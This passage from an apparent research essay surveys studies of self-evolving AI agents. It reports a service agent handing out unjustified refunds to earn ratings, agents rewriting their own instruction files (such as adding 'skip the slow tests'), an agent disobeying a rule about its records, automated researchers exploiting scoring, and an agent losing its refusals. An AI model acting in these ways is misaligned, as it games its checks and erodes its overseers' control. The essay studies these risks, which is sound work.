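In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent kept records of its conversations and customers' ratings. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and soon began offering refunds too freely. Shao and colleagues found similar behaviour when they wrote the records themselves for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models often repeated whatever had earned high ratings, against the interests of the customer or the company, and none did so without the records.

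*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent can reinforce its own mistakes. The agent stores its highly rated conversations and later uses the ones that resemble the present case as a guide. If a rating rewards the wrong thing once, the agent may copy the mistake and store more highly rated examples of it.

The service agent may have learned a false belief about how to serve customers, or it may have started to pursue ratings. It may even have come to value refunds in themselves, like the man who keeps running after he stops caring about his weight. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could tell the agent that refunds now lower its ratings. An agent that pursues ratings should then stop giving refunds, while one that values refunds in themselves should continue. If the agent stopped only when told that refunds were hurting the company, a mistaken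 belief would be the best explanation.

The later *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tries to isolate the cause more carefully by keeping the model fixed and letting only its memory grow. Its household agents learn from harmless tasks and then receive a separate set of harmful instructions, so harmful examples in the training tasks can't explain the result.

### Notes and instructions that agents write for themselves

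Many agents read files of instructions, memories or saved skills before they start work. Some can also write to these files, which lets them change their later behavior without editing their weights or program. SEABench studies agents that revise their own controller files, which direct how they work. A single event can have a lasting effect through such files. For example, a coding agent's file might tell it to run every test before it finishes. If the tests take too long one day, the agent might add "skip the slow tests". The next day, it would read that line as a standing instruction, with no memory of why it was added.

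The logs from *Hyperagents* include an agent that changed its own standard for judging research papers. The agent noted that an earlier version had accepted 53% of papers and been right 61% of the time, while the latest version accepted 94% and was right only 52% of the time. It concluded that a recent change had gone too far, and rewrote its reviewing instructions so that borderline papers would fail. This changed its frame of reference, but its aim of matching the conferences' decisions stayed the same.

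People can read these files, which is much easier than interpreting weights, but reading them once isn't enough because circumstances can change while a file stays the same. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines whether an earlier evaluation still suffices when the conditions for authorizing an action change. For example, a saved routine for issuing refunds might pass every test, then become unsafe when the company starts requiring a manager's approval.

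Some designers forbid the edits that worry them most. The prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tells each agent to make one focused change and not to modify tests or evaluation code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent disobeyed a similar instruction about its records, so it is safer to put the evaluation out of the agent's reach, where possible, than to rely on the prompt.

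### Models that help to build other models

AI companies already use models to develop later models, so a model could have a successor without ever editing itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* stated in April 2026 that frontier models were contributing to the development of their successors. News reports about a paper Anthropic published in June differ on how much of the company's code its model Claude writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives 80%, while The Decoder's headline gives over 90%. Both figures rely on Anthropic's own account.

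An AI system can write most of the code without deciding what the next model should be like. According to The Decoder, Anthropic places itself on a path where efficiency keeps growing but people keep control of the direction. Both outlets report that human review of code has become the bottleneck. A change that reviewers miss could affect a later model's behaviour without anyone intending it.

Models can also change another model's behaviour on purpose. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrains other models, with little human help, to reduce faults such as flattering the user. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude work as an alignment researcher, choosing training methods and data to make other models behave better on public tests without losing ability.

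Claude found methods that helped with all ten faults tested. For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers' methods closed 20%. If a model had started out honest in 60% of cases, that would mean 94% instead of 68%. The best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had worked with. This makes it less likely that Claude had merely found a way to score well on one particular test.

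An agent that wanted a successor with a certain disposition would need this kind of skill and access to the successor's weights. But Claude found suitable changes by repeated testing rather than by predicting their effects, and people chose the targets. The result is evidence of what such a system can do, but it doesn't show what the system would do if it could choose the targets itself.

In earlier work, Anthropic found that automated researchers sometimes exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated, and concluded that the main difficulty was shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the mistakes that remain after such a process will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. If that is right, a company could train a successor with the wrong disposition while its results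 improve on every test it runs.

### By accident or by choice

These systems are evidence that an agent's goal can change by accident, if "goal" means a pattern in behaviour. The clearest case is the coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests, since nobody had asked for that change and nothing suggests that the agent preferred it. The evidence that anything deeper than behaviour changed is weaker, because the agent that lost its caution through its notes regained some of that caution after one extra instruction.

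Agents can also have the means to change a goal. Several of these systems can edit their own instructions, SEAL can alter its own weights, and Claude can find training that changes other models' dispositions in a chosen direction.

No experiment here shows an agent choosing a new final goal. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, a parent stays in the archive unchanged, its children differ from it, and a fixed rule favours some of them. The typical agent in the archive can therefore change a great deal without any individual agent changing its goals or frame of reference. This neither refutes nor confirms the finality argument, because nobody checked whether agents avoided rewrites that threatened their instructions.

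Researchers could use an archive like the one in *Hyperagents* to test whether agents protect their goals. They could give the first agent a second aim that the benchmark ignores, such as writing all its comments in French, and make it as easy to edit as the rest of the code. If the aim disappeared about as fast as other lines that don't affect the score, the agents would not be protecting it. If it lasted much longer, or if agents restored it after a careless rewrite removed it, that would be some evidence of goal preservation. The researchers could then make French comments slightly lower the score. Agents that kept writing them would have fewer offspring, so the aim might vanish from the archive even if most individual agents tried to keep it.
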